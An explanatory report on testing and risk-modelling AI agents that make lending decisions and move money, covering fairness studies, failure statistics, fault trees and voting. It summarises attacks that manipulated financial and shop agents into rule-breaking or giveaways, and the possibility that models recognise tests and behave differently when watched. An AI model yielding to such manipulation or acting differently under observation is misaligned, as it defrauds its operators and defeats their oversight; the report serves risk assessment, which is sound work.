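The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same data. This substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a validator who checked only how well the model ranked borrowers would have seen almost no difference. But US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way, and the correction would have reduced the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points. The study is limited because it relied on the platform's own estimates of race and gender, which came from names and locations, and because the profit test cannot detect unfair refusals.

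The people Black and colleagues interviewed described no common standard for finding a less discriminatory model. Many firms remove one input at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Other modelling teams refuse to give up any performance. One interviewee complained that firms nonetheless let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% through drift before they retrain a model. Interviewees said that firms did this work because they feared examiners. Since the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for neutral practices with unequal effects from its lending rules, though courts have found that the underlying law still prohibits such practices.

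### Language models as credit scorers

A lender might consider dropping its scoring model and asking a language model for the probability of default, but in three studies a conventional model ranked borrowers better. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open language models on records from LendingClub, a US online lender. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) used data on credit card customers and gave the language model a few solved examples. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2026), which dates from 2024, tested OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3.5 on 10,000 LendingClub loans.

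| Study | AUC of language models | AUC of conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Datta and Prahallad | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Yang | 0.51 to 0.63 | 0.64 |

The language models in AlMarri and colleagues' study also had help from LendingClub's own risk grade, which the records included for each loan. Yang's best results came from prompts that contained the conventional model's prediction.

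Calibration was worse than ranking. When Yang told GPT-3.5 to answer as the borrower, it predicted that 1.7% of the loans would fail. When told to answer as a credit expert, it predicted 36.1% from the same loan data. In fact, 12.3% failed. Current models are much stronger, and these studies do not show how well they would do. But a lender that used one would have to treat any change to the prompt's wording as a new model and back-test it again.

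Language models are better suited to reading and checking documents, where the lender's agent already uses one. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as assistants for processing mortgage applications. The best commercial model reached an F1 score of 80.8%, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. The models also tended to treat applicants with non-English names as foreign. Four of the nine researchers work at Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company, but the results are not very favorable to the technology.

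Evidence on unfair credit decisions is mixed. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a model given a very short description of each applicant offered Black and white applicants different interest rates. It was also more confident about approving Black applicants with poor credit scores. Both differences shrank as scores rose to about 650. The study notes that lending decisions based on so little information are unrealistic.

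*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, tested Google's Gemma 3 model on fuller mortgage applications. The researchers made 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name. Gemma treated the two groups alike, but the researchers found a strong signal of race inside the model. When they amplified this signal by 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, they could reverse nearly all of some types of decision. This shows that the signal can affect decisions, but not that it does in ordinary use. A more practical finding was that another language model could rewrite the prompt until Gemma became biased against Black applicants.

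Random variation can look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) at first compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case, and found a ratio of about 2.4. But random variation alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are, so most of the apparent bias came from an error in the comparison. After correcting the comparison, they found small but consistent differences only in hiring, where white male names scored lowest, and they claim no general finding.

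A test of final decisions can also miss bias at an earlier stage. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) reports that when several language models made simulated lending decisions, applicants from less prestigious schools had approval rates only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower, but clearly lower scores. The lower scores would matter if a lender used them to set interest rates. The invented lender could send matched applications under different names through its whole system and compare the income the agent reads, the predicted risk, the number of referrals and the approvals.

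## Testing agents that can spend or move money

A scoring model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data, and it moves no money. The lender's agent may approve an application on one run and refer it on the next, and each approval sends out $20,000. The lender has to test the agent on many different cases and check both what it wrote and what happened to the accounts.

### Why an average score is weak evidence

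Suppliers often report an agent's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An agent with a high average may still fail often when the lender uses it.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent that mishandles a particular application one time in ten will pass a single test of it nine times in ten. The agent's actions also change the accounts it works with. For example, if a payment's confirmation arrives late, the agent may send the payment again. Each payment looks correct on its own, so a test that restores the accounts after every step would miss the loss from paying twice.

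The benchmark's mix of applications probably differs from the lender's, and the supplier may have changed the model since the test. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, warns that a commercial model's behaviour depends on the version behind its name, and records the exact name and access date of each model tested. The lender needs the same record to know which of its test results still apply to the agent it is running.

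### Weighting the tests by real use

An operational profile is the mix of cases a system handles in real use. Suppose a lender tests an agent on 1,000 loan applications and counts every wrong decision or payment as a failure. To weight the results by the operational profile, the lender sorts applications into types, measures the failure rate for each type, and multiplies each rate by the number of applications of that type it receives.

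| Type of application | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Applications a month | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digital documents | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 |
| Scans and photographs | 400 | 12 | 3% | 1,900 | 57 |
| Altered documents | 200 | 40 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 54 | 5.4% | 10,000 | 117 |

The agent failed 5.4% of the tests, but the lender should expect it to fail on about 1.2% of real applications. The test set was harder than real use because the lender included many altered documents. A random sample of 1,000 applications would have contained only about ten, too few to measure how often the agent fails on them. A test set made up entirely of clear digital documents would have understated the failure rate, putting it at 0.5%.

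The profile can change over time. For example, if forgers send another 400 altered applications a month, the lender should expect 80 more failures. The lender should also estimate losses separately for each row, because a failure on an altered document probably costs the whole loan, while a failure on a clear one may only mean refusing a sound business.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

The 40 expected failures in the first row are estimated from only two failures in testing. For the rarest and most expensive errors, such as paying a loan to the wrong account, the lender may see no failures in testing, and it needs to know how much it can conclude from that.

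If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound | Wrong payments in 6,000 loans, at the bound | Money lent, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
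| 300 | 1% | 60 a month | $1.2 million a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 a month | $120,000 a month |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 2 or 3 a month | $48,000 a month |

After 300 tests without a failure, the lender can claim only that fewer than 1% of payments will be wrong. To claim fewer than 4 wrong payments in 10,000, the lender needs about 7,500 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so the same claim would then require nearly 12,000 tests. Correcting the agent and repeating only the failed test isn't enough, because the corrected agent may make new mistakes elsewhere.

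A pilot of 20 loans a day would take just over a year to reach 7,500 loans, and the lender would have to start again if the supplier changed the model.

A lender can run the agent on past applications in a copy of the payment system, and a program can then check in moments whether 7,500 payments went to the accounts named in the applications. But if a loan officer needs ten minutes to judge whether an approval was sensible, checking all 7,500 would take her 1,250 hours. The lender can therefore get strong evidence about wrong accounts and duplicate payments, but will have much weaker evidence about poor judgment.

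The agent alone also doesn't need to reach 4 in 10,000 if the lender's other safeguards stop most errors, but the lender then has to calculate how the safeguards work together.

### Repeated runs of one case

A tester could reach 300 runs quickly by putting 30 applications through the agent ten times each, but those runs would not be independent. Suppose the agent misreads every bank statement that shows withdrawals in brackets, and 5% of applications include such a statement. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 applications has one, in which case all 300 runs could pass. With 300 different applications, the chance of missing the problem would be less than one in a million.

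The 300 runs could provide little more evidence about new applications than 30 tests, which support only a claim of "below 10%". Repeated runs still help show how much the agent's behaviour varies. If the agent mishandles an application one time in ten, ten runs of that application have a 65% chance of revealing the problem.

### FinVault

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well financial agents resist people who try to make them break rules. It used 31 simulated scenarios based on regulatory cases, with permission checks, logs and databases that the agent could change. The researchers could therefore check what an agent had done to the records instead of relying on its own account.

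The scenarios contain 107 vulnerabilities, such as a way to obtain a fraudulent approval. The researchers tried eight kinds of attack on each. The resulting 856 attacks, plus 107 ordinary requests, made 963 test cases. They tested ten models, including the five below.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities where at least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
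| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most robust model on average. But a fraudster who fails can try something else, so the last column matters more to a lender, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in that column.

The two columns also show that the eight attacks on each vulnerability are not independent tests. If each attack had an independent 6.7% chance of success against Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one would have succeeded on about 43% of the vulnerabilities. The actual figure was 26%, because the successes were concentrated on the same vulnerabilities. The 856 attacks therefore provide less evidence than 856 unrelated cases would.

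Yang and colleagues also tested three models designed to detect attacks. The best caught 61% of them but raised a false alarm on 30% of ordinary requests. At that rate, the lender would get about 100 false alarms a day. Another model flagged ordinary requests more often than attacks.

The lender can't convert these percentages into expected losses. The benchmark counts every successful attack equally, whether it leaks one record or approves a large fraudulent loan, and its mix of vulnerabilities follows regulatory cases rather than any lender's applications. Even the results for credit are an unreliable guide to lending, because the paper's appendix includes an insurance claims scenario in that category. The paper appeared in January 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The lender would learn more by repeating the method with its own database and the attacks it expects.

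### Trading agents

Before testing how an agent behaves, an assessor can check whether its design includes the necessary limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) audited 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describing these designs includes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven designs have public code, and none of that code includes a loss or position limit that is enforced outside the model.

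The code also cannot send orders to a broker, so these seven releases cannot lose money as they stand. The danger is that a firm will connect one to a broker and assume that the published design includes the limits. Four of the seven lack a component that their paper or documentation describes.

A limit inside the model can be useless if the agent responds too slowly. The researchers ran TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs, five times in its fastest configuration, and it typically took more than four minutes to make a decision. In 2000 a fake press release cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. At that speed, TradingAgents would have made fewer than four decisions before the fall ended.

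Wang and Saxena gave the same fake press release to three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three sold their entire holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the models prevented the crashes.

A poor rating in the audit means that a paper doesn't describe a control, but the working system may still have it. When the researchers also rated the seven code releases, the results matched the papers' ratings in only 39 of 63 cases, and the code rated better in most of the others. An assessor should therefore inspect the version that will run.

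Xue's study applied such limits to five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, as they made 52 weekly decisions about an S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether, using historical prices. A separate program reduced or blocked any order that exceeded the fixed limits, and it intervened in 28 to 41 of the weeks, depending on the model. All five models lost money, from 12.5% for Kimi K2.5 to 30.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a simple rule-based strategy gained 1.5%.

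The limits did not make trading more profitable. In a related test, Xue ran two models with and without them. Both lost more with the limits, although their largest fall from a peak was slightly smaller. The effect of the limits also depended on the period. They reduced the rule-based strategy's loss in 2021–2023 from 35% to 16%, but they also reduced its gain in 2024–2026 from 40% to 2%. A firm that tested only the later period might have removed limits that it would soon need.

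In another of Xue's tests, with 51 stocks, GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to put 160% of the portfolio's value into two classes of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its reasons for buying each class sounded plausible, but it overlooked that the two rise and fall together. A lending agent could make a similar mistake by approving loans to 50 financially sound suppliers that all depend on one supermarket. Tests that score each application separately would not detect this.

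### Trials with real money

Some companies have let agents run small businesses with real customers and real losses. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model's instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and not to order far more than the shop could hold. It sold goods below cost, and staff talked it into large discounts. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a shop.

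In a second phase, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better software and branches in other cities. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It changed the model and the tools together, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

Customers elsewhere still found weaknesses. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a vending machine agent to give away its entire stock. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), such machines lost over $1,000.

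Andon Labs then moved to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent with a $100,000 budget. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reports that the agent forgot to schedule staff for opening day. Four months later the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. The agent had approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop.

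Andon Labs also started a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at one time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

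These losses are weak evidence of how an average business run by an agent would perform. Each comes from a single business with start-up costs, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Market's rent alone is $7,500 a month, which comes to $30,000 over four months. The trials are more useful as a source of failures to test for. For example, the lender could check whether its agent remembers that it has already lent to the same owner under another business name. An ordinary database of past loans would be safer than relying on the agent's memory.

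Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial that compared two models. In December 2025, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them during negotiations. In the version of the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The researchers also ran three other versions, and in two of them each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

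On average, the stronger model sold items for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought them for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when the stronger model sold it and $38 for the same bicycle when the weaker one did.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs, and of the 28 who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results from the weaker one. Anthropic notes that the participants were volunteers from its own staff and that the market was not especially competitive. Still, a firm whose agent negotiates with customers can't assume that those who get a bad deal will complain, so it has to compare the prices directly.

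### What simulations leave out

In a simulation, other people behave as the designers expect. The simulation can leave out, for example, a forger who studies which forgeries were refused last month, or a bank that changes its login procedure without notice. A clean result therefore shows only that the agent handled the situations the designers thought to include.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Invented company names, round account balances or a bank that does not exist could reveal a test. If the agent then followed its instructions more carefully than usual, even 7,500 tests without a failure would be weak evidence about real payments, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use.

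Historical tests have a related problem, because a model may have learned from its training data what happened next. In two tests based on market crises, Xue removed the dates so that the models could not use them to recall the event, although a model might still recognise the pattern of prices.

The lender can make its tests harder to recognise by using copies of real applications with the names and account numbers changed. It can also mix some of these copies into the agent's daily work, with the payment connection set to hold the money. The agent may still recognise the tests, so the lender should compare how the agent behaves in the test system and in live use. If the agent refers 8% of applications to the loan officer in the test system but only 5% of similar ones in live use, the lender should find out why before relying on the test results.

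## Calculating the chance of a loss with fault trees and event trees

The lender pays out a wrong loan if its agent makes a mistake and both checks miss it. Tests give an error rate for the agent and for each check, but the lender needs to know how often all three fail on the same application. Engineers use two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, to combine such rates. A fault tree works backwards from a loss to its causes, and an event tree works forwards from one mistake to its possible outcomes.

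### Working back from a wrong payout

A fault tree starts with a top event, the outcome that the analyst wants to explain. Here it is a wrong payout, meaning a loan that the lender would have refused if the agent had not overstated the applicant's income. The analyst asks what could cause this, then what could cause each cause, and stops at basic events, which need no further breakdown. Gates connect each event to its causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that the output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

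The lender's tree has four basic events, shown with their probabilities.

- Wrong payout (AND)
  - The agent overstates the income enough to turn a refusal into an approval: 2%
  - Nothing stops the payment (OR)
    - Both checks miss the error (AND)
      - The consistency check misses it: 10%
      - The second language model misses it: 20%
    - The payment connection pays a loan that a check has stopped: 0.1%

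Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other. For independent events the formulas are short:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The chance that both checks miss an error is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The chance that nothing stops the payment is 1 − 0.98 × 0.999, or 2.098%. Multiplying that by the agent's 2% error rate gives about 0.042%, or about 4.2 wrong payouts in 10,000 monthly applications.

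A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not be enough to cause it if any one of them were removed. To find the cut sets, the analyst starts at the top of the tree and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row, and each input of an OR gate gets a separate row. The lender's tree has two minimal cut sets.

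| Minimal cut set | Wrong payouts a month |
|---|---|
| The agent overstates the income; the consistency check misses it; the second language model misses it | 4 |
| The agent overstates the income; the payment connection pays a stopped loan | 0.2 |

Analysts often just add the cut sets together. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which both occur, but here the difference is only 0.004 payouts a month.

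The second row contributes little, but it needs only two events, and better checks would not reduce it. If a faulty software update made the payment connection ignore one stop in ten, this row alone would produce 20 wrong payouts a month.

The method works well for ordinary software, which can have a measurable failure rate. Suppose the consistency check silently stops running about once a year and then lets everything through. Jahanian gives a formula for the share of time that a hidden fault like this leaves a check out of action. For rare faults, it is close to the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. If staff test the check once a month, it is out of action about 4% of the time. Its overall miss rate rises from 10% to nearly 14%, and the three-event cut set produces about 5.5 payouts a month instead of 4. A daily test with a planted error would bring the figure back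 to almost exactly 4.

### Working forward from a mistake

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Here the initiating event is an overstated income, which occurs in 200 applications a month. The payment connection adds so little that the tree below leaves it out.

| Consistency check | Second language model | Applications a month | Outcome |
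|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the error | Not needed | 180 | Goes to the loan officer |
| Misses it | Stops it | 16 | Goes to the loan officer |
| Misses it | Misses it | 4 | Wrong payout |

The four payouts total $80,000 a month in loans that the lender should have refused. The event tree also shows what happens to the other 196 applications. If the loan officer wrongly approved one in twenty of them, the lender would make about ten more wrong payouts, more than twice the four that get past both checks. The fault tree has no branch for the loan officer's decisions, so the analyst should add one.

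Each percentage in an event tree has to describe the cases that actually reach that branch. The lender needs the second language model's miss rate on the 20 applications that the consistency check has already missed, which may differ from its miss rate on all 200. The general formula for an AND gate allows for this:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose the lender measured the 20% on all the misread incomes. The second language model then misses 40 of the 200 errors, and the consistency check misses 20. If the two sets of misses overlap only by chance, they share four applications. But all 20 of the consistency check's misses could be among the second language model's 40. The second language model would then catch none of the errors that the consistency check misses, and the lender would make 20 wrong payouts a month, worth $400,000. The number can't be higher, because the consistency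 check stops the other 180.

The lender can measure the overlap by planting errors, but it needs a lot of them. Of 100 planted errors, the consistency check should miss about ten. If the second language model misses two of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on such errors runs from about 3% to 56%, which corresponds to between 0.5 and 11 payouts a month. If the lender plants 1,000 errors and the second model misses 20 of the 100 that the consistency check missed, the range narrows to between 2.5 and 6 payouts a month.

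### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

When safeguards fail together, the reason is usually a common cause. If the agent sends both checks its own summary instead of the bank statement, neither receives the correct income. A forger can also defeat both by altering every figure on a statement consistently, because the consistency check finds no mismatch and the second language model reads the same altered page.

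Engineers describe such overlap with a beta factor, the share of a safeguard's failures that comes from a shared cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for components with different failure rates, which also works for the lender's two checks.

1. Multiply the beta factor, β, by the lower of the two miss rates. The result, *c*, is the chance that a shared cause defeats both checks.
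2. For each check, work out the remaining miss rate, (miss rate − *c*) / (1 − *c*), and treat these remaining misses as independent.
3. The chance that both checks miss an error is *c* plus (1 − *c*) times the product of the two remaining rates.

If β is 0.25, then *c* is 0.025, the remaining rates are 7.7% and 17.9%, and 3.8% of errors get past both checks. The lender then makes 7.7 wrong payouts a month.

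| β | Wrong payouts a month | Money lent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $80,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | $109,000 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | $154,000 |
| 0.5 | 11.6 | $232,000 |
| 1 | 20 | $400,000 |

If the lender's board had decided to accept up to $100,000 a month in wrong payouts, the system would stay within that limit if the checks were independent. It would exceed the limit if just a tenth of the consistency check's misses had a shared cause.

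Shared causes also limit how much extra checks can help. Suppose the lender adds a third check that misses 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, wrong payouts fall from 4 a month to 0.4. If β is 0.25 and the shared cause defeats all three checks, wrong payouts fall only from 7.7 a month to 5.2. The shared cause accounts for 5 of the remaining 5.2, and adding more checks with the same weakness would not remove them.

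### Can more models make a system reliable?

According to the formulas for independent events, a firm could reach almost any level of reliability by adding models. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI vendor Lyzr, make this argument in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system divides a job into small tasks, gives each task to several cheap language models, and accepts the majority's answer. If each model errs on 5% of tasks, and the errors are independent, a majority of five models errs on 0.12%. They report that using up to 13 models when a vote is close reduces errors to 3.4 per million, a manufacturing target known as Six Sigma.

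Independence is an explicit assumption in the paper. But Patel and colleagues also report that errors are correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.4 for repeated runs of one model and 0.08 for models from different families. They give a formula for the effect, in which ρ is the correlation:

error rate of the vote ≤ (1 − ρ) × error rate if independent + ρ × error rate of one model

With a correlation of 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. This is over a thousand times the target, and adding more models does not reduce it.

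Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. They made an algebra mistake, so their expression gives one minus the tolerable correlation. Solving the formula correctly for 13 models gives a limit of about 0.00005.

Independent errors alone would not be enough to reach the target of 3.4 errors per million tasks. The system accepts an answer immediately if four of the first five models agree on it. If the models erred independently, at least four of the five would be wrong on about 30 tasks per million, so meeting the target also requires most of the wrong answers to differ from one another. The researchers acknowledge that voting cannot correct a mistake that all the models share.

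The models in a vote can also share a source of information. He and Yu (2026) study groups of agents that must approve an action before it goes ahead, in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*. They find the smallest number of faulty sources that could reach enough voters to approve something unsafe. If three of five votes are enough, and three voters rely on the same outdated record, the number is one. They prove that this number can remain one however large the group is, and that adding voters without raising the number of votes required cannot increase it.

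He and Yu illustrate this with a simulation. The table shows how often a group of three approved an unsafe action when one source was faulty.

| Group of three | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, different sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, different sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

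He and Yu simulated the voters instead of running language models, and they chose the probability that a faulty source would mislead each voter. The results therefore mainly confirm that the program follows their theory. They have published 120 tasks for testing real models. Their method can miss a dependency that nobody has listed, and it doesn't give the probability that an approved action is safe.

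The theory is still a reason for the lender to check incomes against a record from the applicant's bank instead of adding another language model that reads the same statement. In the simulation, when one source was faulty, the voters also disagreed in about 91% of cases with separate sources and 26% without them. A sudden rise in disagreements between the lender's checks could therefore be an early sign of a faulty source.

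### A small test of three-model voting

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on real language models. They gave saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each model had to list the official hazard statements for a substance, and the vote kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances and excluded three calls that failed for technical reasons.

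| | Failures, one hazard statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 69% to 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 26% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 0.9% to 1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 53% to 70% |
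| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 60% to 89% |

The estimated rates assume that 80% of real cases have several hazard statements. Each range shows how much the estimate changes with the researchers' starting assumptions, but doesn't include sampling error.

The vote was much better than the weakest model but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a voting system with its best member instead of the average one. Voting may still help a firm that does not know in advance which model is best, since it protects against choosing the worst.

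They also calculated how the vote's failure rate would change if the program that counts the votes sometimes failed or if the models shared a cause of failure.

| Share of the best model's failures with a shared cause | Vote counter never fails | Fails 0.1% of the time | Fails 1% | Fails 5% | Fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% to 6.1% | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.4% to 7.1% | 8.3% to 10.8% | 13.1% to 15.5% |
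| Half | 3.5% to 6.5% | 3.6% to 6.6% | 4.5% to 7.5% | 8.3% to 11.2% | 13.1% to 15.9% |
| All | 3.5% to 7.1% | 3.6% to 7.2% | 4.5% to 8.1% | 8.3% to 11.8% | 13.1% to 16.4% |

A vote counter that failed 5% of the time would remove most of the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model. The shared cause seems to matter much less, partly because the method limits it to the best model's failures, which are rare. The two weaker models can still outvote the best one when they fail together. On pages with several statements, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Qwen 43%. Both would fail on about 4% of these pages if their failures were independent, but on 10% if Qwen failed whenever Gemini did.

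The test provides little evidence about how often models fail together. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three, so their failures had a 57% probability of not overlapping by chance alone.

The small number of substances also makes the estimated failure rates uncertain. When the researchers counted each substance once instead of treating every run as a separate case, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4% to 33.5%, and the range for the measured vote widened to 0.4% to 32.2%. The models are older than those a lender would probably choose now, and they may have learned the public hazard classifications in training. Reading hazards from a web page is similar to reading income from a bank statement, but the test did not include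 forged pages.

In the only vote that failed, Gemini did not respond, so both remaining models had to agree, and one of them missed a hazard statement. The lender should therefore also test what its backup procedure does with an application when the second language model is unavailable, because if the system approves the application anyway, there is one less safeguard during every outage.

None of these three papers gives the lender a reliable beta factor, so the lender has to measure the overlap on its own applications or use the whole range from 4 to 20 wrong payouts.

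### Why agents are hard to fit into a tree

Jahanian's worked example includes a relay that fails about once in 1,900 years of operation. Engineers can use a rate like this for every relay of the same type, but the agent's 2% error rate can change with any update to the language model. If the rate doubles, so do wrong payouts, even though the lender's tree looks the same.

An analyst can also leave out a cause. For example, the agent might count money that an owner moves between two of her own accounts as sales. The 2% includes this mistake if the tests included such applicants, because the lender can measure how often the agent overstates income without knowing every reason. A broad basic event like this one can cover unlisted causes of a known mistake, but not a kind of mistake the analyst didn't list. If an owner borrows under three business names, tests of income reading would miss the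 problem because every income figure could be correct.

Forgers learn from earlier attempts, so they can also choose which path through the tree to take. Suppose they use ten templates equally often, and the two checks together miss 20% of forgeries made with one template and none made with the others. The average miss rate is 2%, so 100 forged applications a month lead to two wrong payouts. If the forgers then use only the template that the checks sometimes miss, 100 applications a month lead to 20 wrong payouts.

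Finally, the lender can make a bad decision without any component failing. In the earlier STPA example of outdated bank records, the lender made 24 unsupported loans in four months, or six a month. That is more than the four in the tree, and none involved a misread income. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and event trees when they studied loss of control over AI agents. They argue that the trees miss dangerous interactions between working components and require a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also found no established way to divide a loss of control into steps with measurable probabilities.

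### Ranges, expert estimates and Bayesian networks

Researchers who quantify AI risk accept that single figures are misleading. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk from how often a harmful sequence begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it does. Where records are lacking, they ask experts for a most likely value and a range, using a structured procedure for giving and combining the estimates. The researchers have mainly applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

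They combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary. The lender could do the same with these ranges, each of which it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overstates the income | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Consistency check misses it | 5% | 10% | 20% |
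| Second language model misses what is left | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The middle values give 8 wrong payouts a month. Multiplying the three low values gives 1, and the three high values give 64, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the values are independent and lognormally distributed (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), 90% of the results lie between about 2 and 27. But one mistaken belief, for example that forgeries are rare, could make all three estimates too low. If the estimates always rise and fall together, the 90% range is 1 to 64. So the lender has to consider dependence between its estimates as well as between its checks.

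Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on AI risk for often overlooking such dependencies. They can be represented in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The lender could use one to separate misread incomes by cause.

| Cause of the misread income | Cases a month | Consistency check misses | Second language model misses | Both miss |
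|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged statement | 20 | 16 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Blurred scan | 180 | 4 | 24 | 0.5 |
| All | 200 | 20 | 40 | 13.3 |

The lender should expect 13 wrong payouts a month instead of 4, because forged statements are hard for both checks to catch. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, and the checks are independent within each row. The lender can also use the network to estimate that twice as many forgeries would lead to about 26 wrong payouts a month.

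Bayesian networks have limits too. Jackson and colleagues explain that standard networks cannot contain feedback loops, so they would not model forgers who learn from each attempt. The probability tables also grow quickly. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, and the lender would have no data for most of them.

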